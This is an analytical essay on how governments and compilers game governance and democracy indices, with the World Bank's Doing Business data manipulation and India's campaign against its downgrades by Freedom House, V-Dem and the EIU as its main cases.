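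V-Dem researchers replied that the answer depends on how one defines and measures democracy. Freedom House's reply, *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, makes a similar case using the organization's own data, which showed 17 years of decline. It attributes the disagreement to the range of indicators, since Freedom House scores civil liberties as well as electoral competition. Both replies are reasonable, but neither rules out some drift in coders' judgments. V-Dem uses statistical methods to correct for harsh and lenient coders, but a change of mood that affected all of them at once would be harder to remove.

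In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues used observable facts to predict each country's score on each index. The predicted scores fell, but later and less steeply than some of the original indices. This is probably the fairest test so far of whether democracy has declined, because it uses the kind of evidence that sceptics trust. It may still understate the decline. If rulers have switched to subtler ways of weakening democracy, the same observable facts now go with less democracy than they used to.

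The two sides disagree less than the headlines implied. Little and Meng (2024), in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, write that everyone in the debate accepts that democracy is eroding in at least some countries. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025) recommends using both expert judgements and objective measures, because the first are more open to bias and the second can miss what is hard to count.

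Some of the more recent decline is visible without expert judgement, since military coups account for part of the rise in closed autocracies and nobody disputes that they happened. Other countries, such as Belarus, are classed as closed autocracies because of a judgement about how meaningful their elections are. As of 2026, the evidence for serious decline in particular countries is strong, but the size of the fall in the world average is still open to argument. That uncertainty does little to support a government that disputes its own score, as India's does, because coders becoming more pessimistic worldwide would not explain why one country fell further than others.

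### Moving perceptions without moving conditions

Governments can try to improve their reputations by hiring public relations firms, hosting tournaments and summits, controlling the press, or intimidating survey respondents. Political scientists call this image management. How much it can raise a score depends on whose opinions it influences.

The World Bank's formula for combining sources protects a country's score well against bribing or lobbying one rater, but poorly against a change in what everybody believes. Suppose a country has ten equally good sources, each with an error variance of 0.5. Each source then has a weight of 2/21, or about 0.095. If the government persuaded one rater to raise its mark by a full standard deviation, the country's score would rise by about 0.1, well within the margin of 0.36. If a campaign raised all ten marks by 0.4, the score would rise by 0.38, and the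 margin would not widen, since it depends only on the usual size of each source's own errors.

Public relations firms do much of this work openly. American law requires firms that represent foreign governments to register and disclose their contracts. International events are even more visible. Azerbaijan hosted the Eurovision Song Contest in 2012 and the UN climate conference in 2024, and Saudi Arabia will host the men's football World Cup in 2034.

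Such events don't seem to have raised expert-coded democracy scores, since both countries still score badly. The publicity may still have worked, because its main audience may have been investors and tourists, and nobody knows what the scores would have been without it. But coders answer set questions about courts or elections, which leave no obvious place to credit a well-run summit. Business climate ratings are probably easier to influence, since they rely on broader impressions from people whom governments invite to investment conferences.

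The experiment with American foreign policy officials comes closest to measuring an effect on informed judges. In it, citing a friendly observer may have restored some of the officials' lost confidence.

Control of the press affects the six World Bank scores differently. Censorship should lower a country's score for voice and accountability, which covers media freedom. It may also raise the score for control of corruption, because citizens and foreign raters hear about fewer scandals. An investor who looked only at the corruption score would then see only an improvement. Jiang and colleagues cite research that associates a free press with less corruption, so actual corruption may increase as the score improves. Experts who know the country may be aware of corruption that the press doesn't report, or even assume the worst. The net effect on the corruption score therefore depends on how much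 the raters rely on local news.

Fear can change how people answer surveys. Kaufmann and Kraay warn that respondents may not be candid about sensitive subjects such as corruption, particularly where governance is weak. Suppose that 40 percent of citizens paid a bribe last year and a quarter of them hide it from the interviewer. The survey will show a bribery rate of 30 percent. If the government then arrests a few critics and, as a result, half of the bribe-payers hide it, the surveyed rate will fall by a third, to 20 percent, even though the actual rate has not changed.

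Surveys supply about a third of the observations behind the Bank's control of corruption score, so this error can matter. It is likely to be largest in the worst-governed countries. This resembles the case in which Majka and El-Mhamdi found that a very high score can be a bad sign. The Corruption Perceptions Index is less exposed because it relies on experts and businesspeople, although a manager who needs a government licence also has reason to avoid criticizing officials.

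### When exposing corruption lowers the score

Perceptions of corruption can reflect more than publicity. In *Measuring corruption in Eastern Europe and Central Asia*, Knack found that firms in the region reported improvement in most kinds of everyday administrative corruption. Broader perception-based indicators also improved there, somewhat more than elsewhere. But firms saw little change in "state capture", in which powerful interests shape the laws themselves. A single corruption score can't show this difference.

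A worse problem is that outsiders see scandals but not the corruption that stays hidden. Suppose officials in one country make 100 corrupt deals and prosecutors uncover five, while officials in another make 50 and prosecutors uncover 20. A rater who relies on headlines will think the second country is four times as corrupt as the first, when it is half as corrupt.

Brazil may be a real example. In 2014 its police and prosecutors began the Car Wash investigation, which exposed years of bribery at the state oil company, Petrobras. Brazil's score on the Corruption Perceptions Index fell from 43 in 2014 to 38 in 2015. Most of the exposed bribes were paid before then, so the earlier scores were probably too generous. But anyone who read the change as a trend would have concluded that corruption was getting worse just as prosecutors were starting to punish it. Brazil also went into a deep recession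 in 2015, so part of the fall could be a halo effect in reverse, and one case isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

Whatever the cause in Brazil, a government that cares about its rank has a reason to keep prosecutors and auditors away from its officials. This is gaming, because it keeps the score higher than it would otherwise be while leaving the corruption in place. Some leaders may instead purge rivals to look tough on corruption, but that could backfire if people take the arrests as proof of how bad corruption was.

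Surveys can reduce the influence of news coverage by asking people whether an official demanded a bribe from them. But these are also the questions that frightened people are least likely to answer honestly, so switching to them replaces one source of error with another. Jiang and colleagues note that the Global Corruption Barometer, Transparency International's large household survey of citizens' views, ended in 2023.

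## Pressure on compilers: the Doing Business data changes

A government that thinks its score is too low can complain to the organisation that calculates it. Doing Business offers the fullest record of where such complaints can lead, because the World Bank hired lawyers to review its files. In 2017 and 2019, Bank staff changed nine figures in ways the report's method did not justify. Each edition drew on about 490,000 data points.

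Eight staff who admitted changing data reported the problem to new managers in June 2020, and the Bank paused Doing Business that August. In December it published a management review and an internal audit, neither of which named the people responsible. In January 2021 it hired the law firm WilmerHale to identify them. According to *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), the firm's lawyers collected about five million documents, read 80,000 of them and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. They did not recheck the data, since the Bank had already done so. They also couldn't recover anything from employees' phones, which the Bank wipes when people leave or upgrade.

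### China in the 2018 edition

China ranked 78th in the 2017 edition. Between mid-2017 and April 2018 the Bank was negotiating a capital increase with its member states, and China's attitude mattered. Jim Yong Kim, the Bank's president, led the campaign for the increase with Kristalina Georgieva, its chief executive, who has headed the IMF since 2019. From May 2017 senior Chinese officials complained to Kim that the rank did not reflect their reforms. He replied that the method might need an update, but encouraged them to make reforms that would raise the rank under the existing method. He told the lawyers that he gave every complaining country the same answer.

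On 11 October 2017 Kim's office received the final ranks, which put China 85th. China's score had gone up, but the scores of countries ranked near it had gone up more. One of Kim's aides wrote that China was not "coming out OK". A manager approved the report for printing on 16 October anyway, and the next day Kim's aides called the team in to discuss how China could do better. The managers and staff considered several options over the following days.

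| Option | Result for China | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Add data from Hong Kong, which ranked 5th in its own right | 70th | Georgieva rejected it for political reasons |
| Add data from Macao as well | Unknown | The team collected no data there |
| Count only the better of Beijing and Shanghai | Higher | It would have raised competing countries too |
| Change three data points | 78th | The Bank published it |

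On 19 October the head of the Bank's research department, which produced the report, advised Georgieva to publish the real numbers and explain that China had improved but its neighbours had improved more. Later that day, according to staff, she asked Simeon Djankov, her adviser, who had helped to found Doing Business, to see the report through to publication. He and a few team leaders chose three figures to change, for starting a business, credit and taxes. The changes raised China's score by nearly a point and returned it to 78th, its rank the year before.

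The head of research told Georgieva he could "live with" the solution. He recalled that she thanked him for doing his "bit for multilateralism", which he took to mean not angering China during the capital talks. The weekend before publication, she went to a Doing Business manager's home to collect a printed copy and thanked the manager for helping to solve the problem. She told the lawyers she couldn't remember why she had gone in person.

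### Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition

Besides ranking countries, each edition listed those that had improved most. In the August 2019 draft of this list, Jordan came first and Saudi Arabia second. Djankov, by then a director in the research department, told the team to find a way to move Jordan down, because the country was in economic and social difficulty and he thought the report would lose credibility if Jordan came top. He sent an employee to Jordan to check whether its reforms were genuine, and they were. The team then raised Saudi Arabia's score instead of lowering Jordan's. It gave Saudi Arabia an extra point for its law on debts and cut the estimated time firms needed to comply with a new sales tax. The United Arab Emirates had a similar tax, so the team had to change its figure too, but its rank stayed at 16th.

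The changes to Azerbaijan's data lowered its score instead. Djankov suspected that the government had influenced the lawyers and accountants who answered the Bank's questionnaires. The team checked the country's data and confirmed the large majority of the reforms, but omitted three on his instructions. He also brought forward a change in how the report scored protection for minority investors, after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. The three omissions lowered the country's score by nearly two points and removed it from the top improvers. Azernews' *World Bank* reports that the correction raised its score from 76.7 to 78.5 and its rank from 34th to 28th.

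His suspicion was plausible. Bank staff told an outside panel of economists, which the Bank had asked to review the report's method, that they believed officials in several countries had told respondents what to answer. Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues (2021), in *Doing Business*, add that nobody had documented these cases publicly. If the Azerbaijani government had done the same, the team's check would settle the matter only by using evidence that officials couldn't influence, and the lawyers do not describe how the team did the check. But a director who distrusts a country's data needs a rule that applies to every country. Djankov invoked an unwritten one, the "Uzbekistan Protocol", which some of his colleagues had never heard of as an established principle.

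### Why the changes were small

The team leaders looked for figures that were open to "reasonable question" and whose alteration would do the "least damage" to the rest of the report, because any local lawyer could have spotted a false number. China's law on secured transactions, which governs loans backed by collateral, met both conditions. The team had at first declined to give China full credit for it, but experts disagreed about the law's effect, so more credit was defensible. No other country had the same law, so a higher mark for China would not raise anyone else's score.

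Such calls could move a country several places in the ranking. The index of legal rights for borrowers and lenders ran from 0 to 12 and made up 6 percent of the overall score. One more point on the index added (100 / 12) × 0.06 = 0.5 points to the overall score, or about five places near the middle of the table. Saudi Arabia's index rose from 3 to 4 through such a call.

Each altered figure could look acceptable when checked on its own. The changes were improper because managers had decided on the result before anyone looked for the reasons, and a reviewer can detect that only from the record of who changed what, and when. The World Bank's internal audit, *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), counted 112 changes that the team made across three editions after circulating drafts within the Bank. Nine of these lacked a properly documented reason, the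 same nine that staff had reported. Three levels of reviewers were supposed to approve every figure, but roughly half of the nine had passed all three. The reviewers were on the same team, and worked for the same managers, as the people making the changes.

### Why staff complied

The auditors interviewed 15 members of the team. Nine said managers had pressed them, directly or indirectly, to manipulate data, and eight of the nine had done so.

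In 2017 employees heard that the order came from the top of the Bank, and they thought they would lose their jobs if they refused the president or the chief executive. In 2019 the pressure came from Djankov himself. He told a team meeting that he had connections in the Bank's ethics office and would find out if anybody complained about him. Nearly all the employees Machen and colleagues interviewed described a team run by fear. Consultants on short contracts worried that they would lose the right to stay in the United States if the Bank didn't renew them, and permanent staff described demotions and lost promotions that they blamed on their refusals. Employees went to senior managers only after Djankov had left the Bank.

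People who have admitted altering data have a reason to stress their fear. But they gave similar accounts to the auditors and the lawyers, and former subordinates were nearly unanimous about Djankov.

The Bank had also written down very few of its rules. Staff objected that the late change to the investor-protection score broke a policy against announcing a new method and applying it in the same year, but none of them could produce the policy in writing. With a written rule to cite, an employee could have refused an order without having to set their own judgement against a director's.

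### Selling advice to the countries it ranked

The Bank sells consulting to middle- and high-income countries through its Reimbursable Advisory Services, and some of these contracts targeted items that Doing Business scored. After the 2018 edition, senior managers worked with Chinese officials on advisory projects to improve China's results. Saudi Arabia had extensive contracts, and after its officials complained about their 2019 result, Bank employees worked hard to include Doing Business in those contracts.

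This gave the Bank two reasons to want a paying client to rise in the rankings, since it earned fees and a better rank showed that its advice worked. Members of the ranking team told the lawyers that colleagues on the advisory side lobbied them on behalf of client countries. The Bank had barred Doing Business staff from advisory work on the indicators they scored, but several said such conflicts were impossible to avoid. The Bank's lending created a similar interest. Alfaro and colleagues cite a draft evaluation that counted 681 lending projects, worth $15.5 billion, whose justification or goals relied on Doing Business.

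The conflict of interest is beyond dispute, but the evidence that it caused any particular change is weaker. For Saudi Arabia, the lawyers list possible motives for Djankov. The Bank had large contracts with the country, he had predicted in a speech there that it would gain from the Bank's advice, and he hoped it would host a revived club for reforming countries. The lawyers cite no document linking a contract to a data point. Djankov said the idea had come from two officials in the Bank's Middle East department, who denied it.

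### What the foreign governments did

Machen and colleagues allege no improper conduct by Chinese or any other foreign officials, and describe officials' interest in their countries' ranks as often keen and legitimate. China's representative on the Bank's board said that "everyone" would be relieved if China's rank improved, and another official told Georgieva over dinner that she was responsible for ensuring that the report recognised China's reforms. Paul Romer, the Bank's chief economist until early 2018, told a reporter in an interview carried by the Daily Maverick that China had often pressed Bank staff to alter draft reports. Member states lobby the Bank about most things, and nothing in the lawyers' account suggests a bribe or a threat.

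China's rise to 78th still counts as gaming, because officials pressed for a higher rank and got one while the rules facing Chinese firms stayed the same. The Saudi case is less clear, because officials complained and bought advice but nobody has shown that they asked for the changes. The Emirates gained a slightly better score by accident. The data changes harmed Azerbaijan's government, which had paid for influence in the Council of Europe.

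### Denials and doubts

Georgieva rejected the findings on the day the Bank released them. A day later, she told IMF staff that she had only asked people to "double-check, triple-check" the Chinese data, according to *The World Bank's Deregulation Guide Goes Down in Flames*, an article on Inequality.org. In a longer statement, she accused Kim's office of manipulation and said she had stepped in to block the Hong Kong proposal, the Gulf Times reported. She also denied any link between the ranking and the capital increase, according to Reuters.

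The lawyers agree that she rejected the Hong Kong idea. They dispute her account of what happened next because staff said she asked for another way to raise the rank. She denied bringing Djankov in.

Djankov told the lawyers he had played no part in revising the 2018 edition and had no memory of an email in which he praised the new figures and approved publication. He said he had spent most of the period in London, but the Bank's entry records showed him in its Washington offices shortly before publication. He also said a manager had decided to leave out Azerbaijan's reforms, but the manager and several colleagues contradicted this. Djankov nonetheless defended the decision as correct. He admitted he might have been wrong to apply the new investor-protection method immediately. Kim said his aides might have mistaken his wish to know China's rank for a wish to improve it, and the lawyers found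 no proof that he had ordered any illegitimate change.

Critics also attacked the investigation. Georgieva's lawyer, Lanny Breuer, said WilmerHale had broken the Bank's staff rules by not telling her that she was a subject of the inquiry and not letting her respond to its findings, Lawder and Shalal reported. WilmerHale replied that it had followed all the Bank's rules and had told her its report would go to the board, according to BloombergQuint's *Georgieva hires attorney Breuer for defense on World Bank probe*. A second lawyer sent the Bank's board a 17-page letter arguing that the main conclusion rested on a false assumption, Rappler reported. In *US Congress Should Investigate David Malpass’s Attempt to Remove IMF Managing Director*, Mark Weisbrot, co-director of the Washington think tank CEPR, accused WilmerHale of targeting Georgieva and accused the Bank's president, David Malpass,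 of trying to remove her.

Denying someone the chance to answer serious findings before publication is a fault, if it happened, but it bears much more on Georgieva's part in the affair than on the data. Before the lawyers started work, the Bank had concluded that China should have ranked 85th, and staff had admitted making the changes. The case against Djankov rests on emails, entry records and several witnesses. The case against Georgieva is thinner, consisting mostly of other people's recollections, a short email telling the head of research to "wrap this up", and the visit to the manager's home. The lawyers quote no message in which she ordered anyone to change a figure. The claim about her motive rests on the timing and on how one man understood a remark.

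MercoPress' *IMF Board reaffirms full confidence in Managing Director Georgieva Kristalina* (2021) reports that the IMF's board met eight times on the matter. On 11 October 2021, the board declared full confidence in Georgieva. *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated* (Kurtenbach, 2021) reports that the board said its review "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role, which leaves open the possibility that she had. *IMF board confident about leader despite data-rigging claims* (Crutsinger and Kurtenbach, 2021) notes that a separate inquiry into the Bank's staff was still under way. The IMF gave Georgieva a second term in 2024.

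### The end of the report

In December 2020 the Bank knew which figures were wrong and still planned to publish a 2021 edition. Alfaro and colleagues, whose panel finished its review on 1 September 2021, wanted a major overhaul but called the data unique and assumed that publication would resume. The Bank ended Doing Business on 16 September 2021, the day it released the lawyers' findings, and attributed the decision to all the reviews and audits together (World Bank 2021). Since the Bank had been ready to continue publishing after learning about the altered data, the evidence against its own former leaders was probably the deciding factor.

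### Chile and the effect of a new method

An earlier dispute over Doing Business concerned changes of method that were not secret. In January 2018 Romer told the *Wall Street Journal* that these frequent changes had moved countries up and down the ranking for reasons unrelated to their rules, and that the Bank had misled the public about this. His main example was Chile, whose rank had tended to fall under the centre-left president Michelle Bachelet and recover under the conservative Sebastián Piñera. Romer raised the possibility of political bias, which the Bank never conceded. He left his post soon afterwards.

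A change of method can produce such a pattern without any bias. Suppose four countries have nearly the same overall score, and the score for one of the ten topics is the average of three indicators. The compiler adds a fourth indicator to that topic. No country changes any law, and the other nine topics stay the same.

| Country | Topic score before | Mark on the new indicator | Topic score after | Overall before | Overall after |
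|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 75 | 35 | 65 | 70.5 (1st) | 69.5 (4th) |
| Q | 72 | 72 | 72 | 70.3 (2nd) | 70.3 (3rd) |
| R | 69 | 89 | 74 | 70.2 (3rd) | 70.7 (1st) |
| S | 60 | 92 | 68 | 69.6 (4th) | 70.4 (2nd) |

P's topic score becomes (3 × 75 + 35) / 4 = 65. This ten-point loss lowers its overall score by one point, which moves it from first place to last. Q's score is unchanged, but it drops a place because S has overtaken it. A newspaper in P that compares this year's rank with last year's will report that business conditions have got worse, and the opposition will blame the president.

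The compiler can avoid the false impression by recalculating last year's ranks with the new indicator included, which would show P in fourth place in both years. That requires last year's data for the new indicator, which Alfaro and colleagues point out the Bank had not always collected. They count nine changes of method in the tax topic alone. If several changes in a row happen to reward things a country does badly, its rank can fall throughout a presidency.

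So Chile's record doesn't prove bias, but bias is possible even when there is an innocent explanation, because someone who knows the draft scores can choose which new indicator to adopt, or when. For example, Djankov made a late change to the investor-protection score. The Bank's managers later judged the new method technically sound, and the team applied it to every country. It lowered the scores of many countries besides Azerbaijan, none of which had done anything to deserve a lower score that year.

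### Money as leverage

China had leverage in 2017 because it could choose whether to contribute capital. The United States, the Bank's largest shareholder, used the same kind of leverage more openly. In March 2020 Malpass promised the US Treasury secretary an independent review of how Doing Business scored tax rates. According to Alfaro and colleagues, a press release from a House of Representatives committee showed that the promise was part of an agreement on American support for a capital increase at the International Finance Corporation, the Bank's private-sector arm. That review became the panel's assignment.

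The American demand was easier to defend than what China obtained. Two earlier reviews had recommended dropping the tax rate from the ranking, since rewarding low taxes encourages governments to underfund public services. The demand also concerned a rule that applied to all countries, and independent economists examined it in public. But here too, a shareholder got a compiler to reopen its method in exchange for money. A compiler could just as easily agree to review a sound indicator.

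Private partners can also have a stake. The accounting firm PwC helped the Bank collect the tax data and could use them to win business from governments. The panel knew of no harm from this arrangement but thought the Bank should review it periodically.

Freedom House has long faced a similar suspicion. For years it received most of its income from American government grants, chiefly for programmes that help activists abroad. If that money bought influence over its ratings, they would probably favour the United States and its allies. There is little sign of this in the most obvious cases. Freedom House rates Saudi Arabia, a close American ally, as Not Free, and over the decade to 2020 it cut the United States' own score from 94 to 83 out of 100. A milder bias in the ratings of countries near the boundary between two categories would be much harder to detect.

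Freedom House lost much of its funding in the American aid cuts of 2025. The cuts fell on nearly everybody who received such aid, so they don't look like punishment for a score. Freedom House still criticised Washington in its 2026 edition, which is some evidence that its analysts don't write to please their funder, though by then they had less funding to lose. The World Bank still lends to the countries it scores in Business Ready and relies on the published procedures and safeguards that its officials described to fDi Intelligence.

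The World Bank looks worse than other compilers partly because it opened its files. Nobody has searched the emails of Freedom House or the Economist Intelligence Unit for conversations about where a country was "coming out".

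## Government campaigns against lower democracy scores

Chinese officials could press the World Bank over Doing Business because China was a member and a source of capital. Freedom House, V-Dem and the EIU have no member states, so a government that dislikes its democracy score has less leverage over them. India has campaigned against its lower scores since 2020, and journalists have obtained many of the internal files.

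A government that receives a lower democracy score can argue that the compiler's rules give wrong answers, or lobby the compiler privately about its score. It can also try to discredit the compiler by attacking its motives, staff or funders, or replace the index with one of its own. Only the first two responses can raise the existing score. The other two aim to make readers stop caring about it.

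### Thirty indices shared out among ministries

In early 2020 India's cabinet secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, set up a committee to track about 30 global indices, including ones on hunger, climate risk, corruption and press freedom, and find ways to improve India's position on them. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, coordinated the work. Its evaluation office, DMEO, describes the aims as reform, better public services and more confident investors.

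The plan combined reform with publicity from the start. ThePrint's *Modi govt plans media blitz for 'image correction' to boost India rank* reports that officials divided 800 parameters among 18 ministries and departments. They also planned campaigns to advertise the government's achievements before each index came out, with more coverage afterwards. Some of their complaints could be checked. India ranked 102nd of 117 countries on the 2019 Global Hunger Index, and officials said that up-to-date data would have put it 91st. They also objected that Reporters Without Borders, which compiles the World Press Freedom Index, doesn't publish its list of respondents.

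### The downgrades of March 2021

In March 2021 Freedom House cut India's score from 71 to 67 and its status from Free to Partly Free. V-Dem reclassified the country as an electoral autocracy in the same month. India's Freedom House score had already fallen from 77 in 2018, according to figures compiled by ISAS (2021), a South Asia institute in Singapore. Freedom House scores Indian-administered Kashmir separately, and that score fell from 49 to 28 in a single edition, after the government ended the region's special status and shut down its internet.

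The Indian government replied two days after Freedom House published. According to NDTV's *"Misleading": Centre On Report That Downgraded India To "Partly Free"* (2021), it first pointed out that opposition parties governed many states and that an independent body ran elections. But Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2021* (2021) had given India 34 out of 40 for political rights and only 33 out of 60 for civil liberties. On civil liberties, the government responded mostly by citing law, although the questions were about practice. It cited the constitutional guarantee of free expression, an official advisory on the safety of journalists, and the states' responsibility for policing.

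Other officials dismissed the criticism without arguing the details. The foreign ministry said India needed no "sermons", according to Rediff's *MEA slams US report that downgraded India to "partly free"* (2021), and the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, called the compilers "self-appointed custodians of the world".

### The call to the Economist Intelligence Unit

The EIU had ranked India 53rd for 2020, down from 27th in 2014. The law ministry, which was responsible for that index, wanted to know how the EIU had reached the result, so India's High Commission in London spent months trying to reach Fung Siu, its principal economist for Asia. They eventually spoke by video. (Accounts of the documents disagree on whether this happened in September 2020 or in 2021.)

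The officials asked about the method, the sample size, the contributors and whether the EIU consulted governments. Siu told them it never did and declined their offer of official data, according to The Business Standard's *EIU declined India's offer to use govt data for Democracy Index*. When the approach became public in August 2021, the EIU's chief economist, Simon Baptist, tweeted that "we don't check our scores with governments before release", as The Wire later reported.

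Asking how a score works and offering data are both reasonable, and Kosovo's government had done much the same with MCC. The EIU protected itself against pressure by refusing, but it also gave up a possible source of valid corrections.

Siu's answers also gave the Indian side a better argument, which it seems to have overlooked. According to the officials' notes, she said the EIU relied on the annual reports of organisations such as Freedom House, Human Rights Watch and Reporters Without Borders. If so, a downgrade by Freedom House can lower the EIU's score too.

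The Reporters' Collective, an Indian investigative newsroom, reports that the government's files also named seven researchers in India who had contributed to the EIU's index.

On 15 July 2021, India's law ministry asked officials of the upper house of parliament to disallow a question about the country's position in the Democracy Index because the subject was sensitive. In February 2022, another member asked why India had fallen to 53rd. openDemocracy's *Inside India’s battle to control the democracy narrative* reports that the government also had this question blocked, citing a rule against raising matters controlled by bodies not answerable to the government. By then, the law ministry had been monitoring the index for the government for about two years.

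### What the law ministry's own papers said

While the diplomats were making enquiries, the law ministry's staff wrote briefing papers on the Democracy Index and the World Justice Project's Rule of Law Index. The Reporters' Collective obtained the papers. In one, the staff wrote that India's investigating agencies "have become politicised", as the opposition had been saying. In the paper on democracy, they named criminals in politics and election spending as problems and complained that "law-breakers become law-makers". In another, they cited anti-corruption legislation, including a whistleblower protection law that the government had still not brought into force more than a decade after it was passed.

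The papers are weaker evidence than they look. Nobody knows which officials wrote them, and they are careless. One attributes to B. R. Ambedkar, the main architect of India's constitution, a line about climbing global indices that comes from a lawyer's newspaper column. The remark about investigating agencies could explain why the score fell after 2014, but criminals in politics and costly elections can't, because they are old problems. The same note dismissed the Democracy Index as having "low direct value" because it was perception-based, so the ministry agreed with its critics about some conditions without accepting their measure.

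The Election Commission gave a more useful response. Its 14-page submission repeated its proposals for fairer elections and its warning that electoral bonds, which let donors fund parties anonymously, could carry illicit money. The programme had brought a real defect to the attention of the government, which could have fixed it but ignored the warning. The Supreme Court struck down the bond scheme in 2024.

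Most ministries did not want to take part in the exercise. The school education department asked the law ministry to drop adult literacy from the list of parameters. Most officials stayed away from a meeting in June 2021, and the law ministry tried to hand the index to somebody else, but nobody would take it. One senior official invited colleagues to suggest measures that better reflected India's progress, such as GDP growth.

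### Attacks on V-Dem

Government supporters attacked V-Dem's funding, particularly the money it received from the Open Society Foundations of George Soros, a longtime target of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's party, the BJP. Venkaiah Naidu, who presided over the upper house, asked there what use "a Sweden report" was. Sympathetic media gave a lot of time to Salvatore Babones, an American-born sociologist who argued that India hadn't changed and that V-Dem's experts, most of them in India, had merely become "depressed". This applies to India the general argument that scores fall because coders become more pessimistic, and it deserves an answer regardless of why it became popular.

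Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's director, told openDemocracy that supporters of the ruling parties had led similar attacks in Turkey and Hungary, but that in India officials led them openly. Lindberg has a stake in the dispute, but the official statements are on record. He also said that two Indian professors had asked to leave V-Dem's international advisory board because BJP supporters were harassing them, and that one of them had more or less lost his university post.

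### The advisers' case

The most careful statement of the Indian government's side is a November 2022 paper by Sanyal and Arora, who worked for the prime minister's economic advisers. They first object that a few unnamed people decide the scores. The EIU leaves about 45 of its 60 questions to experts and does not disclose their number or nationality. Freedom House used 128 analysts for 210 countries and territories in its 2022 edition. V-Dem publishes more about its experts, including that about two thirds are nationals or residents of the country they rate, but it keeps their names secret.

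An outsider therefore can't check whether a compiler has picked a lopsided group of experts. This is a weakness, but publishing the experts' names would be a poor remedy, given what happened to the two professors. A compiler could instead publish the mix of professions, or how much each country's experts disagree.

Their second complaint is that some questions don't suit every country. On V-Dem's measure of how much a country uses referendums, India and the United States both score zero, while Belarus scores 0.064 and Cuba 0.151. The example supports the complaint but does little to explain India's decline, because the referendum measure belongs to V-Dem's index of participation, on which India's score barely moved. The headline Liberal Democracy Index, on which India fell from 0.567 in 2013 to 0.357 in 2021, combines V-Dem's electoral index with its index of legal limits on power and leaves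 referendums out.

Government objections are stronger when they compare scores within one index. For 2021, the EIU gave India 6.18 out of 10 for civil liberties and Hong Kong 8.53, even though Beijing had imposed a national security law on Hong Kong the previous year and police there had begun arresting opposition politicians. It is hard to see how both scores can be right, though the mistake may be in Hong Kong's.

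Sanyal and Arora also show that Freedom House used evidence of a bad situation to claim that it had got worse. Its report on India noted that Muslims held 27 seats in the lower house, or 5 percent, although they make up 14 percent of the population. The previous figure was 22 seats. The report also noted that five journalists had died for their work in India in 2021, more than in any other country. Sanyal and Arora point out that this was 11 percent of the world's total, while India has 22 percent of the world's population outside China. Both points are fair, and Freedom House ought to show what had changed. But India lost 11 points between the 2018 and 2022 editions, spread over ten questions, with two of the points lost on freedom of assembly. Better evidence on journalists and Muslim MPs would affect perhaps two of the ten questions.

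Another of their arguments doesn't work. They take it as a sign that the experts' opinions are the problem that India's marks for free expression and clean elections fell while it kept perfect or near-perfect marks on V-Dem's factual measures, such as the share of adults with the vote. But the suffrage measure stays at 1 as long as every adult can vote, even if the government closes every newspaper.

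One detail counts in their favour. The EIU raised India's score for 2021 because the government had repealed its farm laws after a year of protest, and Sanyal and Arora criticise that too, saying that the EIU was taking a side on farm policy. They were objecting to a mark that had helped India, which people who cared only about the rank would hardly do. (The EIU's stated reason was that the protesters had held the government to account, so the criticism itself seems mistaken.)

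### How much of a credit rating is at stake

Sanyal first warned about credit ratings in June 2020, in a 36-page internal presentation. According to The Wire's *Govt wanted to counter negative commentary on India to avoid sovereign ratings*, he estimated that all subjective factors together made up 18 to 26 percent of a sovereign rating. The 2022 paper gives the Worldwide Governance Indicators alone a weight of roughly 18 to 20 percent. The two figures are compatible because he treats the indicators as the usual proxy for those factors, but a single range can't describe agencies that use different methods. The range for the indicators is plausible for Fitch, whose rating announcements routinely describe them as having a high weight in its model. Voice and Accountability, the indicator closest to democracy, isn't among the three that Moody's uses.

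The democracy indices also supply only part of each indicator. Suppose the six indicators together make up 20 percent of the rating and, as before, each draws on ten equally good sources with a weight of 2/21 each. Freedom House, the EIU and V-Dem then account for 6/21 of an indicator, or 29 percent. If they mattered only for Voice and Accountability, one of the six, their share of the rating would be 20 × 1/6 × 0.29, or about 1 percent. If they mattered equally for all six, it would be just under 6 percent. By this rough estimate, the share of the rating that Indian officials could hope to influence by disputing democracy scores was much nearer to 5 percent than to 20.

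Rating agencies see weak public finances as the main constraint on India's rating, according to CASI, a centre for the study of India at the University of Pennsylvania. In 2022 India's government debt was 81.7 percent of GDP, compared with 40 percent in Indonesia. S&P, Morningstar DBRS and Japan's R&I all upgraded India in 2025, when its Freedom House score was well below its 2020 level. The Indian government's *Economic Survey 2026* (2026) credits the upgrades to prudent fiscal management. The finance ministry has an interest in that explanation, but lower democracy scores evidently didn't prevent the upgrades.

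### A home-made index

The idea of replacing the foreign indices came from Surya Prakash, a former head of the state broadcaster, who wrote to Modi in November 2020 that the world's largest democracy should define democracy and judge other nations by that definition. The prime minister's office passed the letter on, and by March 2021 the foreign ministry was preparing a 33-slide presentation on the strength of Indian democracy. It cited the *Ramayana*, an ancient epic, as evidence of early self-government, and described officials trekking into the Himalayas to collect 16 votes. India organises its elections remarkably well, but it had lost points in the foreign indices mainly for other reasons.

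Al Jazeera later reported that the government had asked the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank that works closely with it, to develop a democracy ranking. A government source said publication was a few weeks away. NITI Aayog replied that it was not developing any such index, but this did not rule out that another body was. The Reporters' Collective could not independently confirm the commission and found that ORF had not published an index.

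A rival index isn't necessarily bad, and Sanyal and Arora's request for independent Indian ones was sensible. But an index that the government commissions to counter its own bad scores would have a more direct form of the conflict of interest that damaged Doing Business.

The monitoring programme continued under the name Global Indices for Reforms and Growth (GIRG). On 1 December 2025 a minister told the upper house that it covered 26 indices from 16 international agencies, with 17 ministries in charge, according to IANS's *Govt follows methodology consistent with global standards to compile key data*. *Government monitors 26 global indices under GIRG framework* (2025), a news digest from the coaching company Vision IAS, still lists the Democracy Index among them. Ministries must study each index's method, carry out reforms where India lags, and contact the compilers to make sure they use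 the latest official data, which the EIU had refused to do.

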